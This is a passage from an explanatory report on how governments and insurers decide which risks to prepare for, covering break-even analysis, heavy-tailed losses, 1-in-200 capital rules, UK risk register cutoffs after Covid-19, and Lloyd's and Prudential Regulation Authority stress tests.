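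The disagreement is sharper about nuclear terrorism. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. If that risk applied to New York and the extra spending halved it, the expected benefit would be $500 billion a year, far more than the cost. Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, pointed out that Garwin's figure implied a 91% chance of an explosion by 2018, and there had been none. But the spending would be justified if the chance of a bomb in central New York were only 3% a year, and at that rate 11 years would pass without an explosion 72% of the time. The lack of an explosion is therefore strong evidence against Garwin's estimate but only weak evidence that the risk is below the 3% threshold. To show that it is, Mueller and Stewart had to rely on the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material, building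 a bomb from it and delivering it unnoticed.

Another objection is that terrorism causes so few deaths because counterterrorism works. By the end of 2017, authorities had stopped 97 of 124 known Islamist plots in the United States. Mueller and Stewart answered that most of the plotters were incompetent. They guessed that letting the foiled plots go ahead would have raised the yearly death toll from six to perhaps 12 or 18. They also doubted that security deterred many people, since a determined terrorist could always find an unprotected crowd.

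That reply weakens the case for guarding particular targets, but deterrence is hard to rule out because nobody can count the plots that never began. CREATE's *Benefit-Cost Analysis for Counter-Terrorism* describes a method that counts deterrence as a separate benefit, alongside making attacks less likely to succeed and less damaging when they do. Any such method must also account for attackers switching to less protected targets, which *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) suggests they do.

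The $200 billion figure for September 11 leaves out some losses, above all the wars that followed. If another such attack would lead to a $2 trillion war, the $75 billion would be justified if the threat were at least one such attack every 15 years, instead of three every four years. A commentary from the Cato Institute, where Mueller is a fellow, objected that this uses one costly policy to justify another. That objection is fair if the same government controls both policies, but a security official who can't control how politicians will react to an attack has good reason to count the war as a loss.

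The commentary took more seriously the argument that fighting terrorism gives people a sense of justice, which nobody can price. It argued that the calculation is still useful because it shows how much extra the public is paying for that benefit.

### Vaccine capacity before a pandemic

During the Covid-19 pandemic, manufacturers expanded their factories while people were dying. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimated the value of building that capacity in advance. Their program would cost $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards. It would provide enough factories and supplies to vaccinate 70% of the world's population against a new virus within six months.

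Glennerster and colleagues combined estimates of how often pandemics of different severities occur with the deaths, lost output and lost education each would cause. They put the expected loss from future pandemics at over $700 billion a year. The present value of those losses, which is their total with later years given less weight, was nearly $18 trillion. The program's expected benefits exceeded its costs by more than $500 billion.

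The result leaves a wide margin for error. The two loss figures imply a discount rate of about 4% a year, which would make the present value of the program's cost about $185 billion, or 1% of the expected losses. The program would therefore pay for itself by preventing 1% of those losses. Its estimated benefit is at least $685 billion, so it would still break even if pandemics were about a quarter as frequent as the economists assumed. By comparison, Marani and colleagues' two estimates for a pandemic like that of 1918 differed by a factor of less than two.

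The capacity is useful only if scientists quickly find a vaccine that works. If they did so in only half the pandemics where the calculation assumed they would, the benefit would halve but still exceed the cost.

### Whose losses count

Vaccine companies don't build this capacity themselves, despite the large expected return. Glennerster, Che and colleagues explain in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that manufacturers often lack sufficient incentives for speed and spare capacity. A company earns money from the doses it sells, but it doesn't collect the value of every life saved or school kept open.

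Leaving out other people's losses makes *L* smaller and the break-even probability higher. Suppose that only £500 million of the £5 billion pandemic loss in the earlier example would fall on the health ministry's budget, and the rest on families and businesses. A ministry that considered only its budget would expect the £20 million stockpile to save it £200 million in a pandemic, so it would buy the drugs only if the yearly chance of a pandemic exceeded 10%. The country as a whole would benefit at anything above 1%.

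Countries acting separately could also easily buy too little, because each would leave out the benefits to its neighbors. Glennerster and colleagues estimated that a program run by the United States alone would bring a net gain of over $60 billion, compared with more than $500 billion for the global one. According to the Development Innovation Lab at the University of Chicago, most countries would still gain substantially from acting alone, because they would be first in line for the vaccine. Brazil, for example, would gain $57 per person.

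Counting everyone's losses also requires a way to compare them. American analyses commonly valued a life at $6 million to $7 million, and a study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested doubling this for deaths from terrorism because people dread them more. Doubling the value would halve the break-even probability if deaths made up the whole loss. A total also may not show who bears the losses. The 25 people whom the smallpox vaccine was expected to kill would mostly be different people from those it saved, and a health worker could accept the calculation but still decline to take the risk.

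### When the expected loss has no limit

Break-even analysis requires an estimate of the expected loss, which for some hazards depends on the largest loss the planner includes. This happens, for example, if a loss ten times larger is only five times less likely, which is roughly what Marani and colleagues found for epidemics.

| Loss | Chance per year | Expected loss per year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
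| £1 billion | 1% | £10 million | £10 million |
| £10 billion | 0.2% | £20 million | £30 million |
| £100 billion | 0.04% | £40 million | £70 million |
| £1 trillion | 0.008% | £80 million | £150 million |

Each row adds twice as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit as rows are added. A precaution that would prevent all these losses for £50 million a year is not worth its cost if the planner counts losses only up to £10 billion, but it is if the planner counts losses up to £100 billion.

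If the chance of a loss greater than *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−*a*), the average loss is finite only if *a* is greater than 1. For epidemics, *a* was 0.71. Clauset and Woodard's exponents correspond to values of *a* of 1.4 for all terrorist attacks but only 0.93 for international ones. No epidemic can kill more people than exist, so the true average is finite, but it depends heavily on the curve's shape near that limit.

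The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman reached a more general conclusion, the "dismal theorem," in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The theorem concerns how much people should pay now to have a little more to live on in a future that might be catastrophic.

The argument starts from the idea that an extra pound is worth more to someone who has less. In a common formula, its value is proportional to *c*^(−*η*), where *c* is what the person has to live on and *η* measures aversion to risk. If *η* is 2, an extra pound is worth 100 times as much to someone who has lost 90% of their income as it was before the loss, and its value rises without limit as income approaches zero.

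Because their data are limited, scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, or how wide the range of possible responses is. Averaging over the possible ranges turns a bell curve into a curve with a much heavier tail, in which extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly. In Weitzman's model, the value of an extra pound grows exponentially as outcomes get worse, while their probability falls only as a power of their severity. Multiplying the two gives larger and larger contributions, so the expected value is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people should give up almost everything they have today to protect the future.

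Weitzman did not recommend this. The model can include a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be, based on how much people would pay to avoid a small chance of death. The expected loss is then finite, but it depends on a limit that nobody knows how to set.

Yale economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. People must be so averse to ruin that the harm has no upper limit as income approaches zero. The same assumption would require them to pay almost any price to avoid the tiniest chance of ruin from an asteroid, which they don't do. The probability distribution must also have a heavy enough tail, because under an ordinary bell curve the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall fast enough to keep the total expected harm finite. Finally, society must be unable to learn and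 respond in time. If warming were much worse than expected, governments could see this over decades and cut emissions faster.

Nordhaus's reply is persuasive against an infinite expected loss, but planners can't use it to choose a finite number. Weitzman answered in 2011 that even with reasonable limits on the tail, losses can be very large, and their size depends on the limits chosen. Governments also have more time to learn and respond for some hazards than for others. They may have decades for warming, but only weeks for a new virus and none after a nuclear explosion.

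Break-even analysis works best when the possible loss has a clear upper limit and the threshold is not too small. People can reasonably argue about whether a pandemic has a 1% chance of happening each year. But if a possible loss is so large that a one-in-a-billion chance would justify the cost, as in some calculations of how much to spend on AI risk, no available evidence can show whether the actual probability is above or below the threshold. Many organizations avoid this problem by setting a minimum probability for the scenarios they consider.

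## Probability cutoffs: the 1-in-200 rule and the reasonable worst case

Planners who set a minimum probability prepare only for events above it, however large the losses from less likely events might be. European law sets an exact cutoff for insurers. The British government uses a less precise one to draw up its national list of risks, and Covid-19 exposed the weaknesses of that list.

### The 1-in-200 rule for insurers

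Under the European Union's Solvency II Directive, which took effect in 2016, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of outcomes over the next year. Capital here means the insurer's assets minus what it owes, mostly to policyholders. The UK kept this standard after it left the EU.

The rule uses a measure called value at risk. If *L* is the insurer's loss over the coming year, the 99.5% value at risk is the smallest amount *x* for which:

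P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ 99.5%

This is the insurer's 1-in-200-year loss. It includes storm damage as well as losses from falling investments, higher-than-expected claims of all kinds, and the bankruptcy of companies that owe the insurer money.

Many insurers use a standard formula, which sets a 1-in-200 loss for each kind of risk and then combines them. Because the worst losses rarely all happen together, the total is smaller than the sum. The formula assumes a 25% correlation between investment losses and losses on property and similar policies. If each has a 1-in-200 loss of £100 million, the combined figure is:

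√(100² + 100² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 100) = £158 million

The 0.5% cutoff reflects how many failures lawmakers are willing to accept. Among 200 insurers that each held exactly the minimum, an average of one a year would lose more than its capital. Each would have an 18% chance of doing so at some point in 40 years. Most insurers hold more than the minimum, but a hurricane or a market crash hits many at once, so failures could come in clusters.

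### Losses beyond the cutoff

Value at risk doesn't depend on how bad the worst 0.5% of outcomes are. Suppose that two insurers have these losses:

| Share of years | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | £10 million | £10 million |
| 0.5% | £100 million | £100 million |
| 0.5% | £120 million | £3 billion |

Both have a 99.5% value at risk of £100 million, so both must hold £100 million. In their worst years, A would be £20 million short and B would be £2.9 billion short. B's shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the rest of the loss would fall on policyholders or on whoever compensates them. B could double its worst loss to £6 billion without having to hold more capital.

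The Swiss Solvency Test uses a different measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss beyond a cutoff. It requires enough capital to cover the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes. For A, that is the average of £100 million and £120 million, or £110 million, and for B it is £1.55 billion. B would still fail if it lost £3 billion, but it could no longer take on larger extreme losses without raising more capital.

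The two rules give similar results when extreme losses are only a little worse than ordinary bad ones. If losses follow a bell curve, the European rule requires enough capital to cover a loss 2.58 standard deviations above the average, and the Swiss rule 2.67. The gap widens as the tail gets heavier. If an insurer's losses had the kind of tail that Clauset and Woodard found for deaths in terrorist attacks, with an exponent of 1.4, the Swiss figure would be more than twice the European one.

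A company can also lower its total value at risk by splitting up, even if the danger is unchanged. Suppose that an insurer has two unrelated policies, each with a 0.4% chance of a £1 billion claim. The chance of at least one claim is about 0.8%, so the 99.5% value at risk is £1 billion. If the insurer moves each policy into a separate company, each company has a 99.6% chance of losing nothing, so its value at risk is zero. Under the Swiss rule, each company would need £400 million and the combined insurer £800 million, so splitting would not reduce the total. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets a general test that the measured risk of two combined portfolios should never exceed the sum of their separate measured risks, which expected shortfall passes and value at risk fails.

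But expected shortfall is harder to estimate because it depends on the size of the largest losses, for which there is the least evidence. With a tail as heavy as the one Marani and colleagues found for epidemics, the average loss beyond the cutoff is infinite unless someone sets a maximum loss, while value at risk is always finite. Neither measure shows what event would ruin the company, which is one reason Lloyd's of London also has its insurers estimate their losses from specific disasters.

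### Reasonable worst cases in the UK risk register

The British government applies two cutoffs to national risks. One determines which risks officials assess at all. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the 2014 and 2016 assessments left out any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. The 2019 limit was 1 in 100,000 over one to two years, which is about the same annual probability if the period is one year and half that if it is two.

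The other cutoff applies within each risk. Officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of the risk that they judge plausible, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They consult experts on each risk to decide what is too extreme, and no single percentage applies to all risks.

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment. Its 95 entries consist of 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Flooding, for example, has separate entries for coasts, rivers and surface water. Because officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but attacks over two, the same likelihood score means a different yearly chance for each group:

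| Score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, accidents and hazards | Yearly chance, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13.4% |

An accident and an attack that each have a 0.05% chance of happening in a year get different scores because the accident is assessed over five years and the attack over two. This gives the accident a 0.25% chance, which scores 2, and the attack a 0.1% chance, which scores 1. The lowest band is not a cutoff, so a risk that scores 1 stays on the register.

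For attacks, officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, according to the Cabinet Office. They assess every scenario's impact on human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behavior, security, the environment and international order. The most severe effects largely determine the overall score, so a disaster that is catastrophic in one respect is not rated moderate just because it is mild in the other six.

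The UK government's reasonable worst case for a pandemic is that up to half the population falls ill and health and social care face much higher demand for several years. In an earlier version, the Cabinet Office assumed that 4% of people with symptoms would need hospital care and 2.5% would die, in an emergency lasting at least nine months. If half of the UK's population of about 69 million fell ill, those rates would mean 1.4 million hospital patients and 860,000 deaths. The 2019 influenza scenario had the same fatality rate, with 820,000 deaths among 32.8 million people who fell ill. The government no longer assumes that the disease would be influenza, but the scale of the scenario has barely changed.

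The meaning of the pandemic's 5–25% likelihood is less clear. Under the 2023 method, it should be the chance of the worst case. But when Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that an influenza pandemic had a 3% chance of happening each year, based on three in the twentieth century, and that the worst case was 750,000 deaths. A 3% yearly chance is 14% over five years, which is well within today's band. Two of those three pandemics, in 1957 and 1968, were far milder than the worst case, so 3% was the chance of any influenza pandemic, not of the worst case.

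The current entry may have the same problem. A pandemic with 860,000 UK deaths would kill about 12.5 people per thousand, while the 1918 influenza killed 5.7 per thousand a year worldwide. Marani and colleagues estimate that the current chance of an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 one is 0.25% a year, or 1.2% over five years, which would score 3 rather than 4. Either officials think severe pandemics are at least four times as likely as Marani and colleagues estimate, or the entry combines the chance of an ordinary pandemic with the deaths from an extreme one.

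The UK Health Security Agency's estimate is higher still. It put the five-year chance of a pandemic caused by influenza or a new coronavirus above 25%, according to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. To compare this estimate with the register's, a planner would need to know how severe a pandemic each one refers to.

### AI as a chronic risk

The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that may need an emergency response. The government covers the evolving impact of AI mainly in a separate analysis of chronic risks, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance.

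Whether officials class a risk as acute or chronic affects how they respond to it. For an acute risk, they prepare a reasonable worst-case scenario, score its likelihood and impact, and plan for the emergency. They assess chronic risks by a different method and address them mostly through long-term policy changes. This approach suits gradual effects, such as lost jobs or declining trust in what people see online.

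Departments must also explain how AI worsens the acute risks they are responsible for. But the likelihood scores may not show the increase, because each band covers roughly a fivefold range. AI could raise the chance of each of ten kinds of attack from 6% to 24% without changing any of their scores. An accident that began with an AI system, such as its operators losing control of it, would need its own acute scenario before anyone could score it or write an emergency plan for it.

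### Planning around one influenza scenario

Hallett found five major flaws in how the UK had assessed risks before Covid-19, starting with its reliance on a single pandemic scenario. The 2014, 2016 and 2019 assessments all lacked a scenario in which a new disease other than influenza killed tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

Officials also made opposite assumptions about countermeasures for influenza and for other new diseases. For influenza, they assumed none, because they thought the effect was too hard to predict. For other new diseases, the 2019 assessment assumed that basic contact tracing would bring an outbreak under control. Officials did not consider a new disease that reached pandemic scale and still required contact tracing as a first step. The UK therefore had no good estimate of how much testing and tracing capacity it might need.

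Even the plan for the smaller outbreak may not have existed. Between 2008 and 2019, the national assessments repeatedly said that the health department had a contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked for that plan, it received only interim plans belonging to two health agencies, one for SARS and one for MERS. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

The government had received warnings about its method. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, recorded concern that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction. In 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that officials were inconsistent in using the national assessment when making decisions about preventing risks. Walport raised the point twice more in 2014 and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound repetitive.

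Katharine Hammond, the former head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the inquiry that the system was supposed to identify useful capabilities and adapt them quickly to whatever happened. This is a reasonable aim, but the influenza scenario was a poor guide to the capabilities a coronavirus would require. Hallett also criticized the failure to consider how the response to an emergency could cause further harm. A government that closes businesses during a pandemic, for example, may borrow so much to support them that it cannot afford enough health care later.

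Hallett also concluded that officials should give less weight to likelihood. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, called the focus on likelihood a mistake because very unlikely events can still have huge effects. But the government's advisory committee on dangerous pathogens had described the emergence of a new infectious disease as "likely" and "probable," while warning that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The plans missed Covid-19 because officials included a new disease but assumed it would be small. Considering a wider range of scenarios might have corrected that mistake, but lowering the probability cutoff would not have.

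### What the engineers recommended, and what has changed

In January 2021 the UK Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its method. The academy recommended that officials generate a range of scenarios for each risk and set priorities by impact and preparedness rather than mainly by likelihood, which is hard to assess with confidence for every risk.

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* describes ways of doing this, such as forming a red team, working through "grim storytelling," and having decision-makers ask which outcome they would most regret. The academy also advised reviewing each risk as often as technology and society change it, rather than at a standard interval.

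Ranking risks by impact alone would put the most extreme disasters first, however remote, so it is important to consider preparedness too. If two disasters are equally bad and equally likely, but only one has a rehearsed plan, officials will probably do more good by spending the next £1 million on the other. But when one disaster is a thousand times as likely as the other, officials still need at least a rough estimate of likelihood to choose between them.

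The government has adopted some of this advice. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) replaced the influenza scenario with a generic pandemic. In its reply to Hallett, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not depend on a single worst case. It noted that departments must consider several scenarios and that the classified assessment lists them separately if they need very different responses. It also promised to pilot, by 2026, a method that considers preparedness instead of likelihood. But it kept the reasonable worst case as its benchmark for capabilities useful in many emergencies.

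By July 2026 pandemic planning covered all five routes of transmission: through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by contact, and through carriers such as insects. The government had also held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in UK history. The initial findings were ready in time for a strategy published in March 2026, and the full report is due in winter 2026. Hallett had recommended publishing findings within three months of an exercise. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), officials are still reviewing how the national assessment should consider multiple scenarios for each risk, and will make changes from 2027.

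### Splitting a risk until it disappears

An organization that uses a probability cutoff can end up ignoring a risk because it was split into more detailed scenarios. Suppose a planning office ignores every scenario with less than a 0.2% chance of happening in the next five years. It plans for a long power failure, which has a 1% chance. Then an analyst splits that scenario into ten, by cause, including a storm, a cyberattack, a software fault and a fire at a substation, each with a 0.1% chance. All ten fall below the cutoff, so the office stops planning for power failures, even though the overall chance of one is still 1%.

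Conversely, anyone who wants to keep a remote danger on the list can describe it more broadly or choose a longer period. A risk with a 0.05% yearly chance is below a 0.2% cutoff over two years but above it over five.

In 2019, British officials could leave out scenarios that were too specific. This was a partial safeguard, but it works only if they then include a broader scenario that covers the same danger. Otherwise, leaving out ten specific scenarios omits the danger, as the cutoff would. A safer procedure is to group scenarios that would cause similar harm, add up their probabilities, and then compare the total with the cutoff.

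### Whether small probabilities can be ignored

Philosophers have disagreed about cutoffs since the eighteenth century. The French naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a 56-year-old man had roughly that chance of dying within a day and did not worry about it.

Monton (2019) defends a modern version of this idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because otherwise they can end up poor for no good reason. Suppose a stranger asks for £10 and promises to return £100 quadrillion by magic. Someone who gives this a one-in-a-quadrillion chance has an expected return of £100. If they maximize expected return, they should pay this stranger and the next one who makes the offer.

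Monton also discusses the St. Petersburg game, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads. In one version, the player wins £2 if the first heads comes on the first flip, £4 on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds £1 to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite, but few people would pay even £100 to play. If the player ignores every result with less than a one-in-a-million chance, only the first 19 count, and the game is worth £19. In the same way, a cutoff removes the infinite expected losses that troubled Weitzman and Nordhaus.

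Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, reply that such cutoffs either lead people to ignore risks they should not or are impossible for ordinary people to apply. Suppose a factory's pollution is certain to kill one person in a city of a million, and nobody can predict who. Each resident has a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A regulator who considers each resident's risk separately and ignores chances that small ignores a certain death. The regulator could add the risks together first, but would then have to identify and estimate all of them, including the tiny ones that the cutoff was supposed to let regulators skip.

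The coin game has the same problem. Each result from the 20th flip onward has less than a one-in-a-million chance, but the chance that the game reaches the 20th flip is 1 in 524,288, which is above the cutoff.

One response is to rank all possible outcomes and ignore only the extreme end, up to a fixed total probability. The philosopher Petra Kosonen calls this "tail discounting." Value at risk works similarly, because an insurer combines every way it could lose money before applying the 0.5% cutoff. Describing a storm in more detail therefore doesn't change how much capital the insurer needs. But the problem returns when the insurer splits into separate companies, as in the example of the two £1 billion policies.

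Monton's argument is most convincing for chances like one in a quadrillion, which no evidence could distinguish from one in a quintillion. It gives little support to a cutoff of 0.2%, about the chance of flipping nine heads in a row. People regularly insure against events no more likely than that.

A more practical reason to use cutoffs is that assessing a risk takes time and money. Whether an assessment is worthwhile depends on the possible loss as well as the probability. A 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of losing £10 million has an expected cost of £100 a year, too little to justify a study. The same chance of losing £100 billion has an expected cost of £1 million a year, which could justify one. A cutoff that falls as the possible harm rises is therefore easier to defend than a fixed one, but it requires a rough estimate of the harm before the assessment begins.

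### Planning for shared consequences

Planners can avoid much of the splitting problem by preparing for what happens to people and services, whatever the cause. Suppose a long power failure would cost a hospital £50 million, and backup generators costing £200,000 a year would prevent the loss. The generators are worth the money if the chance of such a failure is above 0.4% a year. If ten causes each have a 0.1% yearly chance of producing one, no single cause justifies the generators, but the combined chance of about 1% does. The generators also work when the cause is one nobody thought of, so the hospital does not need a complete list.

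UK government officials treat the risk register as a representative sample, so they can prepare for consequences that different risks have in common without a complete list of risks. For 2026, they assessed 23 response capabilities against planning assumptions drawn from the worst cases and had a separate team challenge the results. Reviews of local preparedness included evacuation and shelter, excess deaths, flooding and the loss of telecommunications.

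Preparing for consequences is more useful for coping with a disaster than for preventing one. Generators protect a hospital from a power failure whatever its cause, but preventing the failure requires different measures against storms, hackers and faulty software. Preparing for consequences can also encourage planners to accept harm they might have prevented, as Hallett found with the deaths in the influenza scenario.

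Emergencies with similar consequences can also need different responses. Before Covid-19, British officials assumed that a plan for influenza would work for other airborne diseases. The assumption had some basis, since those diseases also spread quickly at close range and fill hospitals. But the influenza plan did not prepare the country to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale. A shared plan covers only the kinds of response that its scenarios require, so planners should choose scenarios that call for different capabilities. They would learn less about a country's preparations from ten respiratory pandemic scenarios that all require the same beds, staff and drugs than from one scenario with a respiratory disease and another with a waterborne one.

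## Stress tests: choosing a scenario and asking what fails

In a stress test, planners specify a severe scenario in detail, trace its effects step by step, and compare the damage with what the organization can bear. If the damage would be greater than that, the organization has to change something.

Suppose a hospital tests itself against a three-day power failure. Its generators have enough fuel for 24 hours, and its fuel supplier uses electric pumps and can't deliver more until the power returns, so the hospital would be two days short. It can discover this problem without estimating how likely such a failure is. It could then install bigger tanks, find a supplier with its own generators, or plan to move its sickest patients on the first day.

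Planners still have to judge probability at two points. The hospital tested three days instead of three weeks because somebody thought three weeks was too unlikely, and it will need some idea of the odds to decide whether bigger tanks are worth the price. The result also depends heavily on which scenario the planners chose.

### Lloyd's disaster scenarios

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace of many insurers, called syndicates. Each has its own investors, but a central fund can pay policyholders if those investors cannot, so Lloyd's has to worry about the syndicates' total risk. If dozens of syndicates insure the same stretch of coast, each may look sound while the market as a whole has too much at stake in one storm.

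To find such concentrations, Lloyd's writes a list of disasters and has syndicates estimate what each would cost them. Lloyd's, in *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)*, divides the list into three sets:

- **Compulsory scenarios**, which every syndicate reports. They include hurricanes in Florida and the Gulf of Mexico, earthquakes in California and Japan, a UK flood, terrorism and cyber events.
- **Two scenarios that each syndicate defines for itself**, to capture large losses that the rest of the list misses.
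- **Specialist scenarios**, such as an aviation collision or the loss of a major industrial complex, which a syndicate reports only if its estimated loss exceeds a threshold.

One of Lloyd's compulsory scenarios has two windstorms strike the Atlantic seaboard of the United States in succession. In the 2010s, Lloyd's specified a first storm that hit the Northeast and cost the insurance industry $78 billion, and a second that hit the Carolinas and cost $36 billion. Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, and the first storm may use it up, leaving them exposed to the second. A scenario with only one storm can miss this weakness.

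Suppose a syndicate would pay 0.4% of the industry's losses. Its reinsurers cover whatever it loses above $30 million in each storm, up to $250 million for the year.

| | First storm | Second storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before reinsurance | $312 million | $144 million | $456 million |
| Paid by reinsurers | $250 million | $0 | $250 million |
| Loss after reinsurance | $62 million | $144 million | $206 million |

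Lloyd's sets two limits on such losses in its *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance*. A scenario may cost a syndicate no more than 80% of the sum of its capital and forecast profit before reinsurance, and no more than 30% after it. Capital here means the amount Lloyd's assesses that the syndicate needs. If this syndicate's capital and forecast profit total $600 million, the limits are $480 million and $180 million. The first storm alone would leave the syndicate well within both limits. The two storms together would leave it within the first limit but $26 million over the second, so it must buy more reinsurance or insure less property along that coast.

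Syndicates report twice a year. In 2026, reports on policies held on January 1 were due by March 26, and reports on policies held on July 1 were due by August 27. A syndicate that expects to break a limit must tell Lloyd's in advance.

Syndicates also forecast their losses for the year ahead as part of planning. In *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026), Lloyd's asks for a realistic maximum. Some syndicates had previously reported the most they were willing to risk, which was far more than they expected to insure. Lloyd's exempts the two self-defined scenarios from the limits if the syndicate has its own capital model. A useful side effect is that the syndicate has less reason to choose a mild disaster, since a severe one cannot put it in breach. Syndicates that use Lloyd's standard model get no exemption, because Lloyd's considers their own scenarios a better guide to their particular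 risks.

Another limit covers rarer losses that the 1-in-200 rule ignores. For a syndicate with its own model of insurance claims, the 1-in-500-year loss must not exceed 135% of the 1-in-200-year loss. The two insurers compared earlier each had a 1-in-200 loss of £100 million, so their limit would be £135 million. The insurer that could lose £120 million would pass, but the one that could lose £3 billion would fail.

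### How a new scenario gets on the list

A fixed list of scenarios goes out of date. Late in 2025, Lloyd's began work on four new cyber scenarios with outside vendors and the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the companies that run the syndicates. The threats had changed, and syndicates had questioned whether the existing cyber scenarios were still relevant.

Throughout 2026, Lloyd's required syndicates to keep reporting on the old scenarios while also estimating their losses from the new ones, using the policies they held on January 1 and July 1. This lets Lloyd's compare the two sets before relying on the new one. If a new scenario produces much smaller losses than the one it replaces, Lloyd's can ask whether the danger has fallen or the drafters have left something out.

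War is harder to turn into a scenario. The LMA's political risk panel met in January to review progress on several new scenarios, including a limited war in the South China Sea and a credit "doom loop," in which financial losses feed on each other (LMA, 2026). Some of the new credit and political risk scenarios would be compulsory, whereas the existing political ones belong to the specialist set.

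The panel's difficulty was that syndicates did not classify industries consistently, and members had to suggest sources for a common classification. If one syndicate files a chip factory under electronics and another under general manufacturing, Lloyd's cannot add up what the market would lose if a war cut off chip supplies. The drafters need to settle which industries a war would hit and how badly, but not whether the chance of that war is 1% or 5%.

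Lloyd's is also working on when to remove scenarios. The LMA's *Finance, Actuarial and Exposure Management Update, Q2 2026* (2026) describes a planned framework for updating, replacing and retiring them. Every scenario takes staff time, so if none are retired, staff will eventually spend time reporting on outdated risks.

### The live insurance exercise of May 2026

Lloyd's syndicates know their scenarios in advance and have weeks to calculate the results. In May 2026 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, ran its Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test as a live exercise. The regulator released hypothetical bad news in stages over three weeks and watched how insurers responded.

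The 25 participants, including the Lloyd's market, represented more than 80% of the UK's general (non-life) insurance sector. They did not know in advance what would happen in the test, and neither did the regulator's own team, according to a director quoted in Insurance Times.

The LMA listed a global market downturn, a cyberattack that disrupted manufacturing, an earthquake and tsunami in the Pacific Northwest, a North Atlantic hurricane and a UK windstorm. Participants also had to consider trouble collecting money from their reinsurers. Verisk's *DyGIST 2026* (2026), a page for participating insurers, shows updates on May 5, 7, 12 and 14, the last about the windstorm. Insurers had to revise their loss estimates as the news arrived and decide how to respond. Because the regulator had told them not to hold formal board meetings, some set up stand-in boards and met every day.

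The regulator published the results on November 23. No insurer fell below its required capital, the 1-in-200 amount. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reported that the market downturn reduced the sector's capital the most, from 183% of the requirement to 158%. But before any corrective action, the combined events would have pushed most participants past the risk limits they had set for themselves.

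Reinsurance would have covered about 72% of the insured losses, leaving insurers to pay about £28 of every £100 in claims. If reinsurers then failed to pay a quarter of their share, the insurers' cost would rise to about £46, an increase of 64%. No single reinsurer accounted for more than 10% of the participants' gross losses from any one event, which makes a failure of that size less likely. But some insurers shared their reinsurance with other companies in the same corporate group, and could not be sure how much would be left if several of them claimed at once.

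Their rescue plans had a similar weakness. Many relied on money from a parent company, either promised by contract or dependent on the parent's goodwill. The exercise did not test whether parents hit by the same crisis would have any money to give, so the finding that nobody fell below required capital is weaker than it sounds.

Cyber losses were the hardest to estimate. Losses from the attack were fairly modest before reinsurance but in the same range as those from the natural catastrophes after it, which suggests that reinsurers covered a smaller share of the cyber losses. Estimates varied widely between insurers. Several insurers did not know in detail which technology suppliers their customers depended on, so they could not trace how one supplier's failure would lead to claims from many customers.

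Insurers complained about the scenario. In *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* (Seers and Tinson, 2026), Nafisah Hussain of the International Underwriting Association called so many disasters in such a short time "very unlikely." The arithmetic supports this. If five unrelated disasters each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of all five in the same year is one in 10 billion, and the chance of all five in the same three weeks is even lower.

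This is a good objection to using the exercise to set capital requirements, but a weaker one to its main purpose, which was to see how insurers manage a crisis. Combining disasters forces the same managers, reinsurers and parent companies to deal with several demands at once, as one very large real disaster could. KPMG's *PRA Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026) pointed to another way the exercise was unrealistic. In a real crisis, insurers would have had live market data and news from trade bodies, but they would also have had to deal with their customers.

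The exercise required considerable resources. Some firms canceled staff leave and brought in technical experts at short notice. The regulator has no plans to repeat it before 2029, but expects insurers to consider running similar exercises themselves.

### Working back from failure

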